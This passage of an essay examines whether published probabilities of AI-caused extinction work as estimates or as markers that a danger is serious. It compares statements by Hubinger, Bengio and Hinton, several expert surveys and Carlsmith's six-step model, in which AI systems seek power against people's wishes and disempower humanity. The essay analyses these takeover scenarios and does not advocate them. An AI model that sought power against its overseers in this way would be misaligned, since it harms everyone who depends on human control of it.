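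An estimate like Hubinger's combines at least two judgments: how likely it is that somebody will build an AI capable of killing everyone by 2036, and how likely that AI would be to do it. A person who puts the first at 50 percent must put the second above 20 percent to get a total above 10 percent. Hubinger gave neither number, but he did give a reason to worry about the second, which is that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is not clearly on track to have one.

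He also didn't say what precautions he was assuming. Maxwell's summary adds "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in the post. If Hubinger assumed safeguards would stay as they are, better ones could bring the chance well below 10 percent. If he had already allowed for the safeguards he expects, the chance is 10 percent even with them in place.

Hubinger's choice to give a minimum probability makes sense as a reply to Coxon, who evidently expected readers to suspect a publicity stunt. Anyone can say that AI could kill everyone without really believing it. By stating a minimum, Hubinger showed that he meant it, and he didn't have to decide between 15 and 40 percent to do so.

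People can agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still disagree about what to do. Coxon resigned because he thought the companies were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed, and wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. According to Coxon, the company keeps going because it fears that others would build superintelligence less responsibly. On that view, a person can put the chance of extinction above 10 percent and still think that one company stopping wouldn't lower it.

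### Bengio's 1 percent

Yoshua Bengio gave his best-known percentage, 1%, as an example of an unacceptable risk, not as an estimate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, quotes him as saying that extinction and lesser catastrophes, such as the destruction of democracies, would do so much harm that "even if there was only a 1% chance it could happen, it's not acceptable."

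Bengio used the 1 percent figure to set a limit on the risk people should tolerate. His words "even if" and "only" show that he chose a low number for the sake of argument. Astral Codex Ten reports that he had earlier put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe at 20 percent, so quoting 1 percent as his estimate understates his reported view by a factor of 20.

Bengio applied the same 1 percent limit to extinction and to the end of democracy, which is odd if he based it on the size of the loss. Suppose a planner considers extinction a thousand times worse and has equally good remedies for both at the same price. If she should act against the end of democracy at 1 percent, she should act against extinction at 0.001 percent. Bengio would hardly call a 0.5 percent chance of extinction acceptable, so by "1 percent" he probably meant "a small chance".

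The measures he was asking for matter more than the exact limit. He wants independent third parties to examine AI companies' safety methods, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million to build an AI that doesn't act on its own and could help check other systems. If they work, measures this cheap would be worth their cost even if the probability of catastrophe were far below 1 percent. A ban on advanced AI would cost much more, so anyone proposing one would have to say more about how likely the catastrophe is.

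### Hinton's gut feeling

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has repeated his estimate of the risk from AI for years, often with a disclaimer. In a 2025 interview that Fortune reported, he said nearly all experts could agree that the chance of AI taking control from people was very likely more than 1 percent and very likely less than 99. He then gave 10 to 20 percent as a "wild guess". That July, according to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20 percent and said "these numbers are all just gut feelings". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him telling CNN in August 2026 that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling."

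A gut feeling can still be a belief about how likely something is, and Hinton seems to have a rough estimate in mind. When the BBC asked him in September 2026 about a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone, he called it "not unreasonable", as Harford notes, but said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of the same interview, adds that he thought it would be silly to say 1 percent. If he only wanted to say that the danger is serious enough to act on, he would have no reason to reject 1 percent, which Bengio considers unacceptable.

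A month later Hinton described his purpose differently. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said he loved Hinton but hated his predictions, and that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) recounts Hinton's answer in the Guardian. He said he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. If somebody told you a car had a 10 percent chance of overturning, he said, you wouldn't get in. People give a number to show that the risk is serious, though nobody knows how serious.

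This is nearly the threshold reading in a speaker's own words. The car example works like the flight in Chase's defense of the asylum standard, since the passenger would refuse just as firmly at 1 percent. But it also shows that a threshold claim still depends partly on likelihood. The passenger refuses because 10 percent is far above the ordinary risk of a drive. If the car were as safe as any other, the warning would be false, even if the person who gave it didn't call it a prediction.

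Hinton's reply answers only part of Huang's complaint. Hinton himself says that his number has no method behind it, so Huang can't refute the warning by pointing that out. But Huang can still ask why anyone should trust the judgment that the danger is serious, since it comes from the same gut feeling as the number.

Hinton's September and October remarks are compatible. He may both believe the chance is around 10 to 20 percent and mention it because he thinks that is more than enough to justify action. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, reports that Hinton has joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

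But the figure is too loosely defined to be of much use in calculations. At different times he has applied it to AI taking over, to catastrophic harm and to human extinction, which are not equally likely. He has also shortened his timeline for the danger from 30 to 50 years to perhaps 10 or less. He gave a figure of about 10 percent in 2023, raised it to 10 to 20 percent a year later, and has kept it there since.

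People have long made forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. Harford retells the story of an astrologer who correctly predicted the death of a lady at the court of Louis XI. The king planned to have the astrologer killed, but first asked him when he himself would die. The astrologer saved his life by answering that he would die three days before the king. Hinton also has a purpose other than accuracy, but he is more honest than the astrologer because he states it openly.

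### The case against giving a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote AI as Normal Technology, object to governments basing policy on beliefs about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but not to researchers holding such beliefs or companies using them. A tipster doesn't have to explain the odds he gives on a horse race, because people can ignore them, but a government has to justify restricting its citizens' freedom. If it acted on a forecast, the forecaster has to supply that justification. For example, a rule against releasing AI models openly would harm people and companies that benefit from open models, and they could fairly ask how the forecaster arrived at the probability.

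A good theory can justify a probability even for an event without precedent. In one story, Sherlock Holmes announces before a stakeout that he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching the suspect. He can calculate this because he has deduced that the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon. Scientists can similarly estimate the chance of a giant asteroid impact by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power a humanlike AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method much less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

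They also discuss what a forecaster should report when her belief covers a wide range. The usual scoring rules reward her for giving the average. Suppose she finds three theories equally believable, and they put the chance of extinction at one in a million, 1 percent and 29 percent. Her average is 10 percent, although none of the theories gives a figure close to that. A planner calculating the expected loss should use 10 percent, but a listener who concludes that she thinks the true figure is close to 10 percent will misunderstand her.

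Narayanan and Kapoor think people mostly cite these estimates to signal that some group of experts considers the risk significant. They would rather the experts say so than turn vague fears into percentages, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority without giving a number, but they praise it for being blunt.

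A claim about the risk still needs evidence when it leaves out the number. Calling the risk significant implies that it is higher than one in a billion, and the essay's objections to "10 percent" apply to that claim too. A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident either when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That rule is sensible for most laws, but Bengio could reply that the companies are exposing everyone to a danger that hardly anyone agreed to.

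Jake Gold, a software developer, is more concerned with ordinary listeners in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), which he wrote a few days after Hubinger's post. He argues that when people hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science, they assume it is an expert's estimate backed by evidence. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology, but researchers who forecast extinction by AI have none of these.

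Gold also complains that Hubinger graduated only in 2019 and that people like him lack broad experience of fields such as biology, infrastructure and government. This is a weaker point. More experience would help someone judge how societies cope with disasters, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, and Hinton, who is a generation or two older, gives a similar figure.

Gold agrees that AI poses serious risks and thinks it is reasonable to warn about them and explain how things could go wrong. He asks researchers to keep saying that a catastrophe is serious enough to act on, but to stop estimating its probability.

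### The case for giving one

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks critics like Gold expect too much of a probability. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. So does a coin you suspect is biased, as far as you can tell, if you don't know which side it favors. The number describes how likely each outcome is, not how much you know. Similarly, a leading philosopher of religion and a teenager who has barely thought about it can both say they aren't sure whether God exists, and anyone who wants to know how much thought went into either answer can ask.

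That is good advice for a conversation, but most people who came across Hubinger's number had no chance to question him about it.

Alexander also denies that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He considers "Bengio's probability is 20 percent" the same kind of statement as "climatologists believe global warming is real". Neither is an argument, but a listener can learn from either that someone well informed finds the arguments convincing. The comparison works less well for AI, where well-informed people disagree so much that a listener who knows only their conclusions can't tell whose arguments to trust. Scribner reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, calls any estimate a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

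Alexander wants people to read his own figure, a 20 percent chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100, as an estimate. If critics insist that such a number isn't really a probability, he offers to call it a "shmrobability", provided that they treat it exactly like one. Nothing in his essay suggests that he picked 20 percent because it sounds serious.

In his argument, Scott Alexander wrongly says that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50 percent. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on probability* disputes this claim. By the same reasoning, that person should give a 50 percent chance each to AI killing everyone, killing some people but not all, and killing nobody, which adds up to 150 percent. Alexander doesn't need the claim, though, because he thinks people know quite a lot, including that most technologies have not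 destroyed the world.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and Gold accepts that such numbers help technical people compare and update their beliefs. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens when people who don't normally talk in probabilities hear these numbers.

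### What insiders mean and the public hears

Valentine's post starts from that problem with an imaginary argument on social media. An employee of an AI company writes that there is a 20 percent chance of AI killing everyone. A critic accuses AI safety people of spreading fear by pretending to have a scientific model. A defender replies that a probability is only a report of what the speaker believes. Valentine belongs to the defender's circle but has some sympathy for the critic.

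Within that circle, "20 percent" means roughly "unlikely but far from impossible", while outsiders assume that the expert used some established procedure. To show why this matters, Valentine imagines a financial adviser who tells you that your portfolio has a 0.05 percent chance of going bust and later admits that she guessed. You would probably be angry, even if she sincerely believed the number, because you gave it more weight than you would have given a guess.

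The example shows that a speaker can report her belief honestly and still mislead. It is an imperfect match for AI warnings, because a client pays an adviser to do calculations, and her guess reassured him when he might have wanted to check. A researcher's guess of 20 percent is more likely to alarm people and prompt them to check. They would still have reason to complain if they later made an expensive decision because they thought somebody had calculated the figure.

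Valentine offers no survey of either group, so the description of insiders is one insider's impression. Alexander's essay partly supports it. He describes a person weighing the arguments about AI, concluding "yeah, seems kind of likely" or "no, this seems crazy", and then choosing from a system of 100 exact words instead of a few vague ones. On his account, a percentage stands for a phrase, but "20 percent" and "10 percent" stand for different phrases. Valentine evidently agrees, because one of the post's objections to vaguer language is that "you lose the actual estimate".

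### Other ways to say it

Valentine suggests four things a researcher could say instead of a bare "20 percent", and admits that none is a great solution.

She could explain that there are no good models, that researchers disagree about basic assumptions, and that if forced to give a number, she would say 20 percent. This is the most accurate of the four. Valentine worries that anyone who quotes the researcher will drop the explanation, and Hinton's experience supports this. The full headline of the Chinese report on his Guardian interview puts the probability of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, although the article quotes him as saying that he isn't predicting anything. She might do better with a short disclaimer attached to the number, such as "my guess, with no model behind it, is 20 percent". An editor could still cut "with no model behind it", but would probably keep "my guess".

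She could say there is "a small but serious chance" instead of giving a number. If she means 20 percent and listeners take the phrase to mean about 15 percent, as they did with "a small probability" of a flood, the difference matters little. The phrase also lets her state the likelihood ("small") separately from her judgment that it deserves attention ("serious").

The third suggestion is to quote a survey. The researcher would report the median answer in her field and its range of error. This is factually correct, as Valentine says, but it doesn't tell listeners what the researcher believes. It may also make the original problem worse, because a survey figure sounds even more like the result of a procedure than an expert's opinion does. Narayanan and Kapoor regard researchers' combined guesses as misinformation that policymakers should ignore, since the researchers may share biases and none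 of them has a reliable basis for an answer.

Last, she could decline to give a number because the uncertainty is too deep, and say that the risk is "definitely way, way too high" and should be the country's most important policy priority. Valentine thinks this conveys hardly anything, which seems too harsh. She would be telling voters that she considers AI more urgent than war, disease and poverty, which is a much stronger claim than "20 percent" and probably more useful to them. But she would give them nothing to check, because she wouldn't have said how high the risk is or how low it would have to be before she changed her mind.

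Another option is to compare the danger with a familiar one, as LeCun did with nuclear war. This gives some idea of likelihood without implying precision. But most people have no settled view of the chance of nuclear war, so they may learn only that LeCun is less worried about AI.

A speaker can also describe how the catastrophe would happen, as Gold recommends. Harford gives a reason to want such a description even when a good number is available. He describes planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but did not think seriously about what kind of machines would supply it in the 1980s and 1990s. Their forecast may have been exactly right and still useless, because customers could get that power from laptops and game consoles. Likewise, a government that learns there is a 10 percent chance of extinction by AI doesn't know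 from that figure whether to guard laboratories, power grids or the AI companies' own computers.

### Giving the estimate and the threshold separately

In most of these wordings, one phrase is both an estimate and a call to act. A researcher could state the two separately: "My guess is 20 percent, which is not based on a model. I would want outside inspections of AI companies even if the chance were one in a thousand."

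A listener can then accept her threshold but dispute her estimate, or the reverse. If he accepts the threshold but thinks her estimate is ten times too high, his own estimate is 2 percent. That is still 20 times her threshold, so they agree about inspections. Suppose she adds that she would support a halt to AI development at anything above 5 percent. His lower estimate now matters a great deal, because at 2 percent he would oppose the halt even if he accepted that threshold too. The gap between the estimate and the threshold shows how wrong the estimate can be before the advice changes.

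Bengio has given both an estimate of about 20 percent and a threshold for action of 1 percent, though years apart. The asteroid network published both kinds of figure in a single notice for 2024 YR4. Hubinger put his estimate above 10 percent but gave no threshold, so readers had to decide what that chance would justify.

Stating the estimate separately from the threshold for action has its own risks. If a journalist quotes only the threshold, people may mistake it for the estimate, as they could with Bengio's 1 percent. A researcher may also know much less about the right threshold than about the danger. Setting a threshold requires knowledge of precautions and their costs, so Gold's complaint about narrow expertise applies more strongly to the threshold than to the estimate. The researcher could reasonably give her guess at the probability, say how little supports it, and ask the government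 to announce in advance what it would do at 1 percent and at 10 percent.

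## Do AI risk figures behave like estimates or like threshold markers?

Evidence about what AI risk figures mean can come from what researchers say about them and from how the figures change when the question or the respondent changes. If the figures are estimates, they should change in different ways than if they are threshold markers.

| What changes | If the figure is an estimate | If it only marks the danger as serious |
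|---|---|---|
| The deadline is later | It rises | It can stay the same |
| The outcome is worse or narrower | It falls | It can stay the same or rise |
| The question is about a different danger | It often changes a lot | It stays close to the usual level |
| The speaker holds a different view of AI | It can be anywhere from 0 to 100 | Everyone who is worried gives a similar number |

A figure that fails one of these tests may still be an estimate, because sincere people make mistakes about probability.

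### Later deadlines

At a constant yearly risk, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years grows to 27 percent within thirty.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a group of specialists who regularly answer forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their May and June forecasts of whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The panel also made forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The overall figures come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

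| Experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The overall figures are close to what a constant yearly risk would produce. A 0.3 percent chance over the four and a half years to the end of 2030 is about 0.067 percent a year, and at that rate the total would reach 1.6 percent by 2050 and 4.9 percent by 2100. The experts probably didn't calculate this, and the real risk may well vary from year to year. But people who use a number only to signal that a danger is serious have no reason to produce this pattern.

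This is fairly strong evidence that the panel was estimating. The main weakness is that one survey covered all three dates, so the panelists could easily see that they should give larger numbers for the later ones.

A stricter test is to ask different people about different time frames. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and asked others the same question with "within the next 100 years" added. The median answer was 5 percent in both groups.

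The figures could still be estimates, although this seems to count against that reading. The researchers as a group saw a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Someone who expects that may think nearly all the danger falls within the next century, so the deadline would make little difference to their answer.

Most figures quoted in public can't be tested this way because the speaker gives only one deadline or none. Even a stated deadline can be misreported. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) turns Hubinger's "above 10 percent" within a decade into the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030. At a constant yearly risk, 10 percent over ten years is only about 4 percent by the end of 2030.

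### Worse and narrower outcomes

The expert panel also gave smaller disasters a much higher probability than large ones. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert said 62 percent. The overall median for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year was 2 percent.

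Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2100 at 4 percent for nuclear weapons and about 2.1 percent for AI. For extinction, they rated AI the greater risk, at 0.38 percent compared with 0.07 percent for nuclear weapons. The nuclear figure fell more than fiftyfold from the first outcome to the second, while the AI figure fell less than sixfold. That makes sense if a nuclear war would probably leave survivors in remote places, whereas an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity might be able to go on killing. This pattern would be hard to explain if the forecasters had simply given bigger numbers to whatever worried them more.

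The conference researchers were less consistent. Grace and colleagues asked each of them one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment. Nearly all of them also answered a question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better than people, dividing 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

| What the researchers judged | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
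| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming such AI exists | 5% | 9% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet respondents gave it a higher median probability, 10 percent compared with 5 percent for all of them together, as they had in the 2022 survey. Perhaps the mention of lost control made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have misread the question and assumed that humans had already lost control. Or they may have felt that a more frightening description deserved a higher number, which would fit the threshold reading.

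The averages are also inconsistent. Assuming that such powerful AI exists should make a catastrophe more likely, but the average was 9 percent with that assumption and 14 to 19 percent without it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that AI might cause extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence, which could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. A more likely explanation is that people gave catastrophe a lower probability when they also had to assign probabilities to good outcomes.

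These results show that many of the researchers surveyed didn't have a settled probability in mind, but they are weak evidence for the threshold reading, because the same survey found worse inconsistencies about dates. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every *task* better than people, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, it was 2116. On the question about tasks, respondents who named a year for each probability gave dates half as far away as those who named a probability for each year. People don't name a year to say that a risk is serious enough to act on, so the respondents were evidently trying to estimate the date and finding it hard. They may have been doing the same with extinction.

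Public retellings can also keep a number but change the outcome it refers to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization, including through harm caused by people and governments. The institute's September post on automated forecasts describes him as estimating a 25 percent chance of human extinction. Amodei may have meant extinction on one occasion and something broader on another, but an estimate for one outcome can't simply be applied to the other.

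### Who chose "at least 10 percent"?

Grace and colleagues report in their summary that between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median was 5 percent on three of the four questions, so a reader who remembers "10 percent" from the summary will overestimate the typical researcher's estimate.

A median of 5 percent doesn't reflect the large minority who gave much higher answers, while an average of 16 percent depends heavily on a few people who said 80 or 90. Counting the people who said 10 percent or more shows how common serious concern is. Any cutoff would do this, but 10 percent was probably attractive because few readers would dismiss a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Grace and colleagues use 5 percent similarly, calling it a "nontrivial possibility".

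The survey team chose the 10 percent threshold in the summary. The researchers they surveyed answered a question about likelihood and could write any number.

The survey answers seem to gather at round numbers. The middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points on the general extinction question and 29 on the question about lost control. Neither width had changed since 2022, when far fewer people took part. These widths would result if the middle half ran from 1 to 20 percent on the first question and from 1 to 30 percent on the second.

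This clustering makes small changes in wording important. Grace and colleagues describe the same figure as "greater than 10%" in some places and "10% or higher" in others, but everyone who answered exactly 10% belongs only in the second group.

Clustering at 5 percent may also explain why the median has hardly moved. The median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between the last two surveys. If a large group answers exactly 5 percent, many other people can change their answers without shifting the median. Between 2022 and 2023, the average fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. Those drops could reflect new opinions or the wider range of conferences and journals in the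 2023 survey.

### Twenty-four dangers on one scale

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over the five years to late 2030. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from each of the five most severe risks at between 12.8 and 21.5 percent, assuming companies and governments added no new safeguards. The lowest figure was for false or misleading information, and the highest was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design.

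It seems odd that such different dangers should be about equally likely to end in catastrophe. Selection explains part of this, since these five had the highest average severity of the 24, and six of the others were below 10 percent. But even a range from under 10 to 21.5 percent is narrow for a list that includes both discrimination and cyberattacks.

The response format probably narrowed the range of estimates. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who had no idea and divided the points evenly would give catastrophe 20 percent. If half the experts did that and the other half gave catastrophe 5 points, the average would be 12.5 percent. Saeri and colleagues also showed the experts one another's answers between rounds, which may have brought their estimates closer together.

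The definition of catastrophe was also broad, covering more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm such as the global collapse of democracy. An expert could therefore give false information and cyberattacks similarly high figures while thinking of elections in the first case and financial damage in the second.

The forecasting panel's answers suggest that the figures are somewhat high. Its median expert gave a 62 percent chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 16 percent chance by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold was a million deaths rather than 50. They could also count damage to democracy or privacy, so the comparison is rough.

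This suggests that the scale explains much of the band's narrowness. That doesn't mean the experts used their numbers as threshold markers, since a person who spreads points evenly is expressing ignorance rather than calling for action. They also lowered their figures for all 24 risks when they assumed that governments and companies would make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to about 12 percent, and competition between developers fell from about 17 to 7 percent. An estimate should fall under that assumption, but anyone asked to imagine safeguards might feel obliged to lower the number.

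Saeri and colleagues introduced the threshold when they interpreted the results. In a footnote, they call 10 percent a "descriptive reference level" and say that it is not an objective threshold. In their discussion, they nonetheless call such a chance "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks, citing the guidelines of two American agencies that manage dams. In their conclusion, they change "many" to "most". Comparing an estimate with a limit is reasonable, but the fact that 18 of the 24 estimates were at least 10 percent matters less when the estimates depend this much on the answer scale.

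### Six steps to 5 percent

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith showed how he reached his figure in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided one route to disaster by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
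| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

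Carlsmith's total is the clearest example of an AI risk figure that works as an estimate, because a reader who disagrees with one step can change it and see how the total changes. Someone who thinks humanity would rarely recover from the trillion-dollar disaster might raise the fifth step from 40 to 80 percent, which doubles the total. He says he gives numbers because they communicate his best guesses better than phrases like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive.

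All six inputs to Carlsmith's estimate are multiples of 5, including 65 percent, which he had no reason to use as a signal of anything. Many of the figures that people quote as their p(doom) are also multiples of 5, so roundness can't distinguish an estimate from a threshold marker.

He acknowledges that the method still has a weakness, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the final figure. His six probabilities give the same result as six steps of about 61 percent each. Four such steps would give about 14 percent, and eight would give about 2 percent. He also tried a three-step version and again got about 5 percent, but he had tried to keep his numbers consistent and was already used to the six-step argument.

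He had little confidence in the result. Pessimistic and optimistic inputs gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. He wrote that his main point was that the risk was "disturbingly substantive", not the specific numbers. So he used a calculated estimate to support a claim about seriousness, and that claim would hold even if the calculation were off by a fairly large amount.

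In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10 percent. Raising both 40 percent steps to 57 percent would be enough to produce that increase, but he gave only the new total. The revision favors reading his figure as an estimate, since he already thought the danger serious at 5 percent and didn't need a higher number to say so. But the new figure is less informative than the old one because readers can't see how he reached it.

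### From zero to 99.99 percent

Worried people's figures are not similar, as they would be if those people shared one number for "serious". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) begins with the gap between Roman Yampolskiy, at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks the probability is effectively zero. In its survey of experts, those who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned. This suggests that the figures reflect people's beliefs about the arguments. Alternatively, people who read about AI safety may learn which numbers are customary in the field, or worried people may read more about it.

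However, the most extreme figures may not be precise estimates. Taken literally, a 99 percent risk leaves humanity a one in 100 chance of escape, while the 99.99 percent that Scribner reports for Yampolskiy leaves one in 10,000. But both figures plausibly mean "almost certain", much as 1 percent may mean "very unlikely".

Shendruk lists figures for five well-known people in AI, and three of them are only minimums. Eliezer Yudkowsky's is above 95 percent, and that of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is above 80 percent. The figure for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is "above 0%", which means only that a catastrophe is possible. She argues that such a number is "a hunch with a percent sign", but Yudkowsky and Altman clearly differ on how likely a catastrophe is.

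The wide range is strong evidence against a single shared marker, but weaker evidence against a set of several, in which 10 percent means "serious", 50 "I have no idea" and 95 "we are almost certainly doomed". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a 2026 Harvard event answered nearly the same extinction question as the conference researchers. The audience chose a range instead of writing a number, and their median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with the researchers' 5 percent. People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most, AI had advanced in the meantime, and the organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. But some people may also have picked the middle range because they didn't know.

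### People who give a low number and still want action

The best test is whether people who consider the danger important also give it a high probability. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38 percent, and its AI experts put it at 3 percent. Yet when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

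The superforecasters evidently thought AI deserved money without putting the risk as high as 10 percent. They kept the probability separate from the priority, as break-even reasoning requires. They may have favored AI partly because AI safety was receiving little money at the time, so each extra dollar would do more. In a later survey, they divided $50 billion on the assumption that nobody was yet spending anything on these dangers, and they gave more to nuclear risks than to AI. That is also how people behave when they weigh likelihood, harm and cost, and it is strong evidence that the figures are estimates, at least among people with this kind of forecasting practice.

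Superforecasters and the general public may give risk figures that are too low. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that these two groups underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months more than anyone else. The expert panel's risk figures were several times higher for a future with rapid progress, so forecasters who expect slow progress will probably give lower figures for catastrophe. But even a large error would not turn an estimate into a threshold marker.

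### What AI forecasters say

Another comparison comes from the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which Harford calls the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. It takes the median forecast of four leading AI models, which in September 2026 included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast that month for the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01 percent within 12 months, 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. Harford gives a figure below 5 percent for 2050, perhaps because the forecasts change every week.

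These numbers behave like estimates. They rise with the deadline, and the yearly risk they imply is highest between 2030 and 2050, at almost 0.3 percent. The figures for a catastrophe of the same size from any cause are higher, as they should be, at 8.5 percent by 2050 and 19 percent by 2100. When each model assumed faster progress in AI capabilities than it had forecast, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by about 40 percent.

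The models' estimates vary, though less than people's do. For 2050, Opus 5's estimate was 1.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5 percent. The median of 6 percent is three times the expert panel's 2 percent, so AIRO doesn't simply support the lower human estimates.

AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still have to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of question. The models are also not independent of the people whose numbers are in dispute. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers. Even if a model's 6 percent is not meant to get a politician's attention, it may be based on a figure that a person chose for that reason.
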